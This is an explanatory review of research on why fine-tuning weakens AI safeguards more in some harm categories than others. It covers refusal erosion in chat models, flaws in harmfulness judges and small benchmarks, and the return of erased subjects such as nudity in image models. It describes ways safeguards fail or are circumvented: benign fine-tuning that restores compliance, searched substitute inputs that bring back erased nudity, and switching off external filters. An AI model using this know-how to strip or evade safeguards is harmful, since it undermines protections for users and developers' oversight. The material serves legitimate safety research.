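# Why harm categories differ in how easily training removes safeguards against them

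## What safeguards are and what later training changes

Developers train AI models to refuse or avoid certain kinds of output, such as malware, help with fraud, instructions for weapons, or sexual content. Each kind is a harm category, and what it covers depends on the policy or benchmark that defines it. A safeguard is whatever in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) keeps the model from producing that kind of output. Further training can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to, and it weakens some more than others. A model that was equally safe in two categories may become much less safe in one of them.

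*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) tested Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 330 harmful requests, thirty from each of eleven categories. Only 1.22% of its answers were harmful, and these all concerned malware, political campaigning or privacy, not fraud or adult content. The researchers then trained copies of the model further on ordinary tasks. The share of harmful answers rose to 12.41% after training on reasoning problems and to 38.85% after training on medical conversations. Harmful answers now appeared in every category. Fraud was among the three categories where they increased most, but adult content was not.

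In Llama-3, the safeguard on sexual content was not the first to go, contrary to a common claim. The claim fits WildGuard better, a guard model that labels text as harmful or harmless instead of chatting. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that WildGuard at first missed 10% of prompts about fraud and 10% of those about sexual or adult content. After further training on harmless instructions, it missed 30% of the sexual prompts and none of the fraud prompts. These round figures suggest about ten prompts per category, so two or three prompts may account for the whole difference. Still, any explanation of why categories differ has to allow for the order varying between models.

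### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a corpus of trillions of tokens, much of it from the web. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. That includes harmful knowledge, to the extent that the corpus contains it. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given and has no particular tendency to refuse.

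Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show the model such requests paired with refusals, and then usually train it further towards answers that human raters prefer. This takes little data compared with pretraining. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe thousands or millions of examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training mainly solves a routing problem. In their account, pretraining has already given the model an internal representation of harmful content, and safety training connects that representation to a refusal instead of a compliant answer.

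Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset, for instance a company's customer-service transcripts. Each example consists of a prompt and the answer that the model ought to give. Training looks for the change in the weights that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = the sum, over all examples, of −log p(answer | prompt)

Here p(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model, with its changed weights, assigns to the desired answer given the prompt. An example adds nothing to the loss if this probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is one half, and about 4.6 if it is one hundredth. Making the loss small therefore requires making the desired answers likely.

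The fine-tuning loss is summed only over the fine-tuning examples, so if none of them contains a harmful request, the loss doesn't depend on how the model would answer one. Two versions of the model that fit the examples equally well have the same loss, even if one refuses to help with fraud and the other helps. Refusal can therefore erode without anything in the data counteracting the erosion. The examples may also push the model somewhat away from refusing, since they mostly show a prompt followed directly by a helpful answer, and the same weights produce the first words of every answer the model gives.

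### Image models and their safeguards

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers, and cross-attention layers feed those numbers into the denoising network at many of the steps (*TRACE*, 2025). The prompt steers the process, but the network must also have learned from its training images what a dog or a naked body looks like.

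A developer can keep a text-to-image model from producing, say, nudity at several points. Data filtering removes the images before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. Concept erasure changes the finished model. One method, ESD, trains the network further until the prompt no longer produces the subject. Another, UCE, directly computes an edit to the cross-attention weights that substitutes a different subject. A developer can also add an external filter, a separate program that checks the prompt or the finished picture and blocks it. Fine-tuning doesn't change this filter because it isn't part of the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch it off. Differences in how safeguards hold up under fine-tuning must therefore come from the weights.

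### Three states behind the same result

A model that doesn't produce prohibited material when asked may be unable to produce it, or may be able to but decline. It may also still have the ability, but something has disrupted the process that leads from the prompt to the output. A count of harmful outputs can't distinguish these three cases because it is zero in each.

The difference is partly between capability and propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model may know how to explain the development of a bioweapon and refrain from doing so. Of the three models, only the one that is unable lacks the capability. The other two lack the propensity, for different reasons, and fine-tuning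 would have to do something different to undo each state.

Fine-tuning can undo an inability only by teaching the model what it lacks. Harmless data do not contain what is missing, so a safeguard based on inability should survive fine-tuning on them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this approximately by removing the weights that contribute to harmful answers from three models, then fine-tuning both the pruned and intact versions on harmless data. After fine-tuning, the intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while the pruned version scored 0.036. The gap was much narrower in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, where the intact version scored 0.224 and the pruned version 0.153. A pruned model may still know a good deal about harmful subjects, so these figures probably understate how well a real inability would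 withstand fine-tuning.

A model that merely declines a request already knows how to fulfill it, so fine-tuning only has to make it more likely to comply than to refuse. There is now fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning does this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for instructions on robbing a bank. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the request, and it still refused after fine-tuning on school mathematics. After fine-tuning on general instructions and answers, however, it began to lay out a plan. This example alone does not show whether the model that complied could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or could still distinguish them and complied anyway.

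To find out, they fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on eight chat models before fine-tuning, then applied the same probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins, the harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. The separation there fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in versions that had kept refusing. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information the internal states carry, but not whether the model uses it.

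Guo and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method. Training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe answers from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. When they translated the model's intermediate layers into words, refusal still grew stronger from layer to layer, but compliance now rose earlier and higher. Supplying the opening words of a refusal, without changing the weights, could halve the rate of unsafe answers. *DataShield* (2026) also attributes the damage to a greater tendency to comply, because harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable inside the fine-tuned model. These results are evidence against the simplest version of an early suggestion by Qi and colleagues, that the model forgets its safety training. The model seems to keep its ability to recognise harm but lose some of the connection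 between recognising it and refusing.

Safeguards that disrupt a model's route to the material itself are easiest to find in image models. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes erasure that destroys a model's ability to generate a subject from erasure that only steers the model away from it. The researchers erased ordinary objects and art styles by several methods, then looked for traces of them. One method, UCE, seemed to work with plain prompts, as a classifier recognised the erased subject in only 4.4% of the pictures. When the researchers searched for inputs that might bring the subject back, the figure rose to 71.2%. A harsher method, which directly lowers the likelihood of the subject, stayed at 0.6% in both tests but did more damage to unrelated subjects. Results can also depend on the type of test, since one method that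 held up well against searched inputs brought the subject back more often when given a half-finished picture to complete.

If an erased subject is still in the weights, fine-tuning only has to reconnect the prompt to it, and that might happen by accident. Researchers use the term "resurgence" for the return of an erased subject after training on unrelated images. The same doubt applies to language models. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that methods meant to make a model "unlearn" information often leave it easy to recover.

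When fine-tuning disturbs a chat model's route to refusal, it removes a safeguard. Erasure creates a safeguard in an image model by disturbing the route to the prohibited picture.

Measurements can confuse these states in both directions. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that small models may look resistant to tampering because their harmful answers are poor, even though their safeguards are no stronger. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered harmful requests with single characters, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A comparison between harm categories is subject to both errors if a model is more competent in one category than in another.

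### Benign and harmful fine-tuning

Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data and is not intended to weaken safeguards. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of answers that fulfil harmful requests, so becoming more compliant directly lowers the model's loss. The examples may also teach the model new harmful material. Qi, Wei and colleagues make a related distinction between ordinary users who remove safeguards by accident and adversaries who do so deliberately.

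Benign fine-tuning does less damage, but still a considerable amount. Qi and colleagues found that training on one benign dataset raised the share of requests that drew the most harmful grade of answer from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. The damage seems to come mostly from what is new to the model in the content or format of the answers, rather than from retraining itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions of two benign datasets but replaced the original answers with ones the model itself had written. Training on these weakened its safeguards far less.

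Training on harmless data is more useful for comparing harm categories than training on harmful data. Harmful examples belong to categories themselves, so a model trained mostly on fraud might well end up with its weakest safeguards against fraud. Harmless data contain no such examples, so if one safeguard still weakens before another, the difference more likely comes from the model. The effect also depends on which harmless data are used. Cao and colleagues found that general instructions and answers usually weakened refusal, while mathematics problems and medical exam questions left it nearly unchanged in all but one of their models. The medical conversations that weakened Llama-3's safeguards so much suggest that the form of the answers matters more than their subject, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

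There are several possible explanations for the differences between categories. Qi and colleagues proposed two: developers may have given some categories more safety training than others, or the pretraining data may have contained more of some kinds of material. The second explanation fits with a proposed tendency called elasticity, by which a fine-tuned language model moves back towards its pretraining distribution. Data filtering may also have left the model unable to produce some kinds of material, while it only refuses to produce others. Finally, refusal may take different forms inside the model for different categories, and some forms may be easier to disrupt.

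## Which categories weaken first in language models

Qi and colleagues first documented in October 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards in some categories more than others. Their test had 30 harmful requests in each of eleven categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies: illegal activity, child abuse content, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, adult content, political campaigning, violations of privacy, and tailored financial advice. They left out legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions, which OpenAI's policy also restricted, because OpenAI's models already answered most of these requests and so had no safeguard for fine-tuning to weaken.

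GPT-4 used the policy, the request and a scoring guide to score each answer from 1 (the model refuses or steers elsewhere) to 5 (the model does everything the user asked). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two collections of harmless instructions, and Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same two and a third that dealt with images. Average scores were between 1.05 and 1.29 before fine-tuning and between 1.61 and 2.47 after. The increase varied by category in much the same way in all five runs. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning appeared consistently more vulnerable than the other categories, which included adult content.

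Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the differences between categories, uneven safety training and uneven pretraining data, but tested neither. They expected that extra safety training in the weak categories would make a model safer overall after benign fine-tuning.

They also argued that the pattern was not simply random noise, since it recurred across models and datasets. This is a good argument against accidents of training but a weaker one against accidents in the choice of prompts, because all five experiments used the same 330 requests. If the thirty fraud requests looked more like ordinary writing tasks than the thirty requests for adult content, fraud would seem to weaken first in every model.

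### Later results by category

The Llama-3 experiment in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* comes closest to replicating the work of Qi and colleagues. It used the same 330 requests, but newer models, different training tasks and a different judge. In Llama-3, harmful answers about malware, fraud and political campaigning increased most, both after training on reasoning problems and after training on medical conversations. Qi and colleagues had named these three categories and one other. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, many of the harmful answers again concerned fraud and political campaigning. Google's small Gemma-2-2B gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the requests after the same two kinds of training, too few to rank the categories.

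Evidence from other prompts is harder to find. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) tested three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, on the ten categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the models were most vulnerable to requests about fraud and privacy. The paper does not single out sexual or adult content, which is also one of the ten categories. But the paper studies harmful fine-tuning, so the training examples may have influenced which categories weakened.

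In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that which categories end up weakest depends mainly on the training examples and not on the model's original safeguards. They tested four chat models that differed widely in safety at the start. Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to about 2% of 1,900 harmful requests, and Mistral to 53%. They then trained the models on harmful answers from thirteen categories. The models whose safeguards weakened ended up with almost the same pattern across categories, whatever their pattern had been before. They were weakest on illegal activity, malware, physical harm and fraud, and strongest on legal opinions and health advice, with pornography in between. Training on a second set of harmful examples produced a different pattern. One set made the models more likely to comply with requests for financial advice and the other had little effect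 on such requests, although both sets contained examples of financial advice.

One proposed explanation for why some categories weaken more is that their training answers are more alike, and a model can pick up a repetitive pattern quickly. On a measure where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.795 for malware answers and 0.636 for answers about legal opinions. The explanation fits the study's figures only in part, because physical harm (0.670) and illegal activity (0.660) were among the worst-affected categories even though their answers were less alike than those about pornography (0.685).

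Studies that use harmless training data avoid this complication, but they often leave out the sexual category. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) breaks its results down into chemicals, copyright, cybercrime, manipulation and other crime. Its tests used prompts designed to get around safeguards. In one test, harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate for manipulation from 11.8% to 23.5% and lowered the rate for cybercrime from 37.5% to 31.3%. In another, manipulation fell from 35.3% to 29.4% and cybercrime rose from 31.3% to 43.8%. The percentages are consistent with 17 prompts about manipulation and 16 about cybercrime. If so, each change reflects a difference of only one or two prompts.

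There is little evidence that the safeguard on sexual content weakens first in text models. None of these studies of chat models lists sexual content among the categories that weakened most. The WildGuard result fits the claim, but it rests on two or three prompts and does not concern a chat model. Nothing suggests that the safeguard on sexual content is especially durable either, since Llama-3's harmful answers increased in every category, including adult content. The evidence for early weakening is strongest for fraud, which is among the weakest categories on three sets of prompts and under several judges. However, the results from benign fine-tuning all come from the same thirty fraud requests.

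### How much thirty prompts can show

Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses 15 of the 30 requests in a category. The thirty requests stand in for all the requests that someone might make in that category, and another thirty would have given a somewhat different count. When the observed rate is exactly one half, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% range for the true rate as

0.5 ± 1.96 / (2 × √(n + 1.96²))

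where n is the number of requests. With n = 30 the range runs from about 33% to 67%. With the ten requests per category that some benchmarks use, it runs from 24% to 76%.

Chance distorts rankings more than single figures, because the category at the top of a list is often there partly by luck. After benign fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 31.8% of requests received the most harmful grade. If the true rate had been 31.8% in all eleven categories, chance in selecting thirty requests for each would still have produced an average gap of about 27 percentage points between the highest and lowest categories, which would look like a clear ranking on a chart. Repeating the training wouldn't expose the error if the requests stayed the same.

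Larger test sets give steadier estimates, but their prompts are usually spread unevenly across categories. Zhang and colleagues had 484 requests about hate speech and only 73 about pornography. At an observed rate of 50%, the uncertainty range is about 46% to 54% for hate speech and 39% to 61% for pornography. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) pools the prompts of four benchmarks, including those of Qi and colleagues, before comparing models by category. The pool has 327 prompts on violence, physical harm and weapons, but 157 on non-violent crime. Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but it mixes prompts that different people wrote to different standards.

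### Where each category starts

Even with perfect measurements, which category weakened most can depend on how the drop in refusals is calculated. For example, fine-tuning might reduce a model's refusals from 99% to 79% of requests in one category and from 60% to 45% in another. The first category weakened more in percentage points (20 against 15) but less as a share of its original refusals (20% against 25%). The difference is much larger when measured by the odds of refusal, meaning the number of refusals for each request that the model fulfils. Those odds fall from 99 to about 3.8 in the first category, a factor of 26, and from 1.5 to 0.8 in the second, a factor of less than two.

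The choice of measure matters because fine-tuning that weakens every safeguard equally can look selective. If it divided the odds of refusal by seven in every category, a category with a 99% refusal rate would fall to 93%, while one at 60% would fall to 18%. Measured in percentage points, the second safeguard would seem far more fragile, although the training had affected both equally. A ranking by percentage points may therefore mostly reflect which safeguards were already weak.

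Llama-3 shows some sign of this. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers in three categories, and two of them, malware and political campaigning, were among the three where harmful answers increased most. Harmful answers about fraud rose just as conspicuously from zero, so the starting level can't easily explain everything. But zero out of thirty is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and the model may have been closer to complying with fraud requests than the count suggests.

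Models often refuse sexual requests less reliably than other harmful requests even before further fine-tuning. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that, among the models of 2024, Mistral's tended to accept more than half of the toxic prompts about sex, while every model tended to reject those about self-harm. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave plain harmful requests to eight open-weight models that had not been fine-tuned further for the test. The unsafe rate was 20.31% for sexual content and 1.56% for violent crimes, against an average of 11.08% over eleven categories. Someone who examined only a fine-tuned version of such a model might well find that sexual content was its weakest category and blame the fine-tuning. That may be one source of the common claim that sexual content weakens first, though the studies do not trace its origin.

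### Variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. The software generates these choices from a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models, which may differ in safety.

Cao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness stays readable inside weakened models, also measured this variation. For each of 40 combinations of a model and a harmless dataset, they ran the training with three seeds. The share of harmful requests that the three resulting models fulfilled differed by a median of 5 percentage points, and by 26 in one combination. In four combinations, some of the models weakened by at least ten points, the researchers' threshold for lost refusals, and others did not. For those four, a single training run would have shown only one of these two outcomes.

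These figures cover 288 harmful requests from all categories. Cao and colleagues do not rank the categories, so nobody can tell from their results whether one seed weakens safeguards against fraud while another weakens those against sexual content. But if the figure for all 288 requests can move by 5 points or more, the figure for thirty of them could easily move further.

Fraser and colleagues found similar variation in June 2025, with five seeds for each combination. At one stage of training, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of 440 harmful requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference arose because the models pick their tokens partly at random, as chatbots normally do, so a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, which varied more after fine-tuning than before.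 The test has 44 categories of ten requests each, so a single changed answer moves a category's score by ten percentage points.

The choice of harmless data usually makes a larger difference than the seed. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, two collections of general instructions each raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points across seven chat models, and a collection of programming instructions raised it by 15. School mathematics weakened only one model, OLMo-2-13B, where the rise was 23 to 35 points. Harmless datasets may therefore also differ in which categories they affect. Qi and colleagues found the same weak categories across three datasets, which suggests that changing the dataset does not completely change which categories weaken, but two of the three consisted of general instructions.

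The results also depend on when training stops. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 31.8% of requests after one pass through the harmless data and 23.0% after five. They suspected that longer training had also made the model worse at writing harmful answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety generally declined during the first two passes and then recovered, but Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness kept rising or stayed high. Categories may recover at different rates, so a ranking of them after one pass may not hold after five.

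### What the judge counts as harmful

Researchers rarely score thousands of answers themselves. They use a program, usually another language model, which can make more errors in some categories than in others.

Qi and colleagues compared several judges on the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after one pass of training on harmless data. GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the answers the worst score, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1.8% and two other common tools, Perspective and Detoxify, flagged fewer than 1%. All three tools look mainly for toxic or explicit language, and working malware or a well-written fraudulent letter contains neither. A ranking based on them would tend to put sexual content and hate speech at the top however the model behaved, which could lead to the conclusion that safeguards against sexual content weaken first.

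Cruder methods make different errors, and a judge that looks only for common refusal phrases gave a figure of 44.6%, well above GPT-4's. In one example, a user asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and the model wrote an article that found no link. The phrase-based judge counted this as a harmful answer in the fraud category because it contained no refusal, while GPT-4 gave it the best possible score.

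Specialised judges have a related weakness. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's model for labelling unsafe text, flags answers more often when they discuss the topic instead of flatly refusing, even if the content is harmless. Benign fine-tuning could well cause the same shift in style from refusing to discussing, so some of the apparent loss of safety may be an effect of the judge. Maple and colleagues also found that language-model judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

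In an extreme case that Vishnubhotla and colleagues described in June 2026, Llama Guard marked many meaningless single-character replies as unsafe. In general, the less coherent a model's answers became, the higher the harmfulness rate that Llama Guard assigned to it. A single letter can't help anyone commit fraud and isn't pornography, so if the judge marks it as unsafe, the reason is presumably the request. If so, the categories with the most alarming requests will seem to have weakened most.

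The judges can disagree even when a model's answers are coherent. The researchers tested this on models fine-tuned on general instructions, which were unlikely to give incoherent answers. They compared Llama Guard's verdicts on harm with those of a second judge, which checks whether the model did what the user asked. The verdicts did not match, and the conclusion about how fine-tuning had affected safety could change with the judge or the set of requests. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, two fine-tuned models received the same request for hate speech, and the second judge recorded both as having fulfilled it, although one had written something essentially harmless and the other something highly toxic.

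### What counts as sexual content

Models treat consensual erotic fiction between adults differently from sexual assault, and both differently from the sexual exploitation of children. A study can miss these differences if its benchmark groups all three into one category.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), the source of the 440 requests that Fraser and colleagues used, has separate categories for sexual crimes, child-related crimes, advice on adult content and the writing of sexually explicit material. Across 56 models, sexual crimes and child-related crimes were among the three categories refused most often, with about 9% to 11% of requests fulfilled on average. Models differed more on advice about adult content. The Gemini and Claude models of the time refused nearly all ten requests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o answered most of them. But GPT-4o refused every request to write explicit material, as OpenAI's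 published rules then required. Sexual content would therefore have been among the best-guarded or least-guarded subjects in GPT-4o, depending on which of these requests a tester chose.

Some benchmarks combine different kinds of sexual content in one category. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) has a single category for pornography, detailed sexual guidance, coercion and sexualised content involving minors. The sexual-content category in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) ranges from erotic fiction and role-play to content involving minors. *ReasoningShield* (2025) joins adult content with sexual offences but keeps child abuse separate. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) has no sexual category. It puts explicit content and child safety in a general group with graphic violence, drug abuse, discrimination and dangerous advice, so its results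 would not show whether the safeguard on sexual content had changed.

Definitions also change over time within the same tool. *aiXamine* (2025) describes an early Llama Guard risk list with one heading for sexual content, which covered erotic descriptions and the promotion of sexual activity, especially where minors might be involved. The later list in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* has separate entries for sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and erotic content. Maple and colleagues use the same three categories, so their high unsafe rate for sexual content does not measure how the models handled requests about sex-related crimes or child sexual exploitation.

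Merging categories can obscure a large change in one kind of request and suggest a change in another where none occurred. Suppose half the requests in a merged category concern adult fiction and half concern child exploitation. Fine-tuning lowers refusals of the adult fiction requests from 80% to 40% but leaves refusals of the child exploitation requests at 99%. The merged refusal rate falls from 89.5% to 69.5%. That 20-point drop is half the actual drop for adult fiction, and it wrongly suggests that protection against child exploitation weakened.

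## Which erased subjects return in image models

Image models allow a more direct comparison between kinds of content than chat models do. A researcher can use the same method to erase a celebrity, a car or nudity from separate copies of one model, fine-tune every copy on the same harmless pictures, and check which subjects return. Few studies have done exactly this, and one that covers seven erasure methods leaves out nudity.

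### How ESD and UCE erase a subject

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's network predicts which part of the picture is noise. Write ε(x, c) for the network's prediction from the noisy picture x and the prompt c, and ε(x, ∅) for its prediction from the same picture with an empty prompt. The difference between the two is what the prompt contributes. Image generators usually exaggerate this contribution, a technique called guidance:

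guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)], with w greater than 1

ESD reverses the sign. As Kim, Choi and colleagues explain in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), it trains the network to respond to the unwanted prompt with a prediction that guidance has pushed away from the subject:

target = ε₀(x, ∅) − λ × [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the prediction of the fixed original model, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses one. Suppose the original model predicts 2 with an empty prompt and 3 with the word "gun". The word contributes +1, so with λ = 1 the target is 2 − 1 = 1. With w = 5, the original model's guided prediction was 2 + 5 × 1 = 7. After training it is 2 + 5 × (−1) = −3, so the word "gun" now steers the picture away from guns.

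The loss measures only the network's prediction when it receives the unwanted words. It reaches zero once those words push the prediction in the opposite direction, even if the network can still draw a gun. Training can achieve this by changing how the network responds to the words while leaving the weights that shape a barrel or a grip mostly unchanged.

UCE needs no training. In the cross-attention layers, the network multiplies the embedding of each word (the list of numbers that stands for it) by matrices of weights. The results determine where in the picture the word has an effect and what it contributes there. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out how UCE replaces each old matrix W_old by the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

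Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + λ₁ Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W_old‖²

The first sum runs over the words to erase. It makes each such word c produce what a replacement c* used to produce, for instance "a person" in place of a celebrity's name, or empty text in place of "nudity". The second sum runs over words p that should keep working, and the last term keeps the whole edit small. Since every term is a square, the minimum has an exact formula. For a single erased word with an embedding of length 1, no preserved words and λ₂ = 0.1, the formula gives

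W c = (W_old c* + 0.1 × W_old c) / 1.1

About 91% of the word's new output comes from the replacement, and 9% is left over from the original. The leftover share is smaller for longer embeddings.

The edit redirects a word but leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including the parts that draw naked bodies. Gong and colleagues showed this by calculating a substitute input for which the edited matrices gave nearly the same output as "nudity" had before the edit. The edited model drew nude figures when given this substitute, even though it drew landscapes and other unrelated pictures when given the word itself.

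Even without such a search, some nudity remains after either method. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the output of the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, 186 after UCE and 121 after ESD. It found 485 in the output of Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data.

### Seven erasure methods and four kinds of subject

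Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, introduced the term "resurgence" and documented it most widely. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned the erased models on harmless pictures from the same domain that never showed an erased subject. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on portraits of ten others. In the other tasks they erased objects (cars, ships and birds), the film character Iron Man, and unsafe content. The unsafe content covered self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, but not nudity.

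Four of the seven methods show the range of results. Each cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning, and a higher score means the erased subject appears more often.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content | Copyrighted character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 | 0.000 → 0.100 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 | 0.000 → 0.367 |
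| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 | 0.100 → 0.267 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

With ESD, harmless training almost completely reversed the erasure of celebrities and objects. The columns are not comparable because each subject was scored differently, so the row does not show that famous faces return most easily and copyrighted characters least. A face-recognition program scored the celebrities, and CLIP, which matches pictures with text, scored the objects. A multimodal chat model judged whether Iron Man was in the picture, and Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, scored the unsafe content. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) later replaced Q16 in their benchmark *SPQR* because of evidence that it is unreliable.

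The tasks also differ in difficulty. The celebrity task erased a hundred people and the copyright task only one character, and resurgence under ESD became much stronger as the number of erased subjects grew. The copyright scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so they may be based on about thirty pictures. If so, ESD's score of 0.100 would mean that three of those pictures showed Iron Man.

A small rise in score can mean that an erasure has failed almost entirely. Fine-tuning raised ESD's score for unsafe content by 0.293, from 0.547 to 0.840. Three other methods ended between 0.848 and 0.876, so ESD's score may have had little room to rise further. If the original model scored about 0.87, which the study does not report, fine-tuning reversed roughly nine tenths of ESD's reduction, and unsafe content would have returned to nearly the same extent as celebrities.

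Which subjects return most also depends on the method and the model. With MACE, some celebrities returned but no objects did, while with EraseDiff, objects returned more than anything else. In Stable Diffusion v2.1, ESD's score for unsafe content rose from 0.155 to 0.780. Its score for celebrities rose about as much, and Iron Man did not return.

UCE's scores barely changed in any column, even though the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the UCE models and usually only a small set of added weights for the other methods. But its unsafe score was already 0.649 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little erasure to undo. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite an earlier argument that UCE works best when a subject is tied to particular words. UCE can redirect a celebrity's name, but violence has no single name and prompts can evoke it in many ways. Nudity may be more like violence, which would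 make it harder to erase in the first place.

Erased subjects can also return when users ask for something else. Some of the fine-tuned models drew an erased object, such as a car in place of an aeroplane, in response to fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for other objects.

### Nudity, a gun and Van Gogh's style

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, come closer to a fair comparison. They erased nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.5, then gave every erased model the same further training on four pictures of a dog. They repeated this with three fine-tuning methods and compared six existing erasure methods with one of their own. The scores below are the share of ordinary prompts that produced the erased subject before and after training with DreamBooth, a common method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures.

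| Method | Nudity | Gun | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.24 | 0.02 → 0.08 |
| UCE | 0.28 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| FMN | 0.52 → 0.83 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.40 |
| SPM | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.02 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.02 → 0.08 |
| ResAlign | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.10 |

Nudity usually returned the most. Its score rose by an average of 15 percentage points across the six methods and three kinds of fine-tuning, compared with 6 for the gun and 5 for the style. Nudity had the largest rise in 13 of the 18 combinations. One exception was ESD with DreamBooth, where the gun score rose by 22 points and the nudity score by 6.

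Different starting levels distort some of these comparisons, as they do with refusals in chat models. For example, FMN still produced nudity for half the prompts before any fine-tuning. Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as words to define what it erases, gives the fairest comparison because it suppressed all three subjects almost completely at first. After DreamBooth, nudity appeared for 30% of prompts, the gun for 14% and the style for 8%, and the order was the same with the other two kinds of fine-tuning. When the researchers searched for prompts that got round the erasure, success rates rose from 12% to 77% for nudity and from 10% to 48% for the gun, but stayed at 20% for the style.

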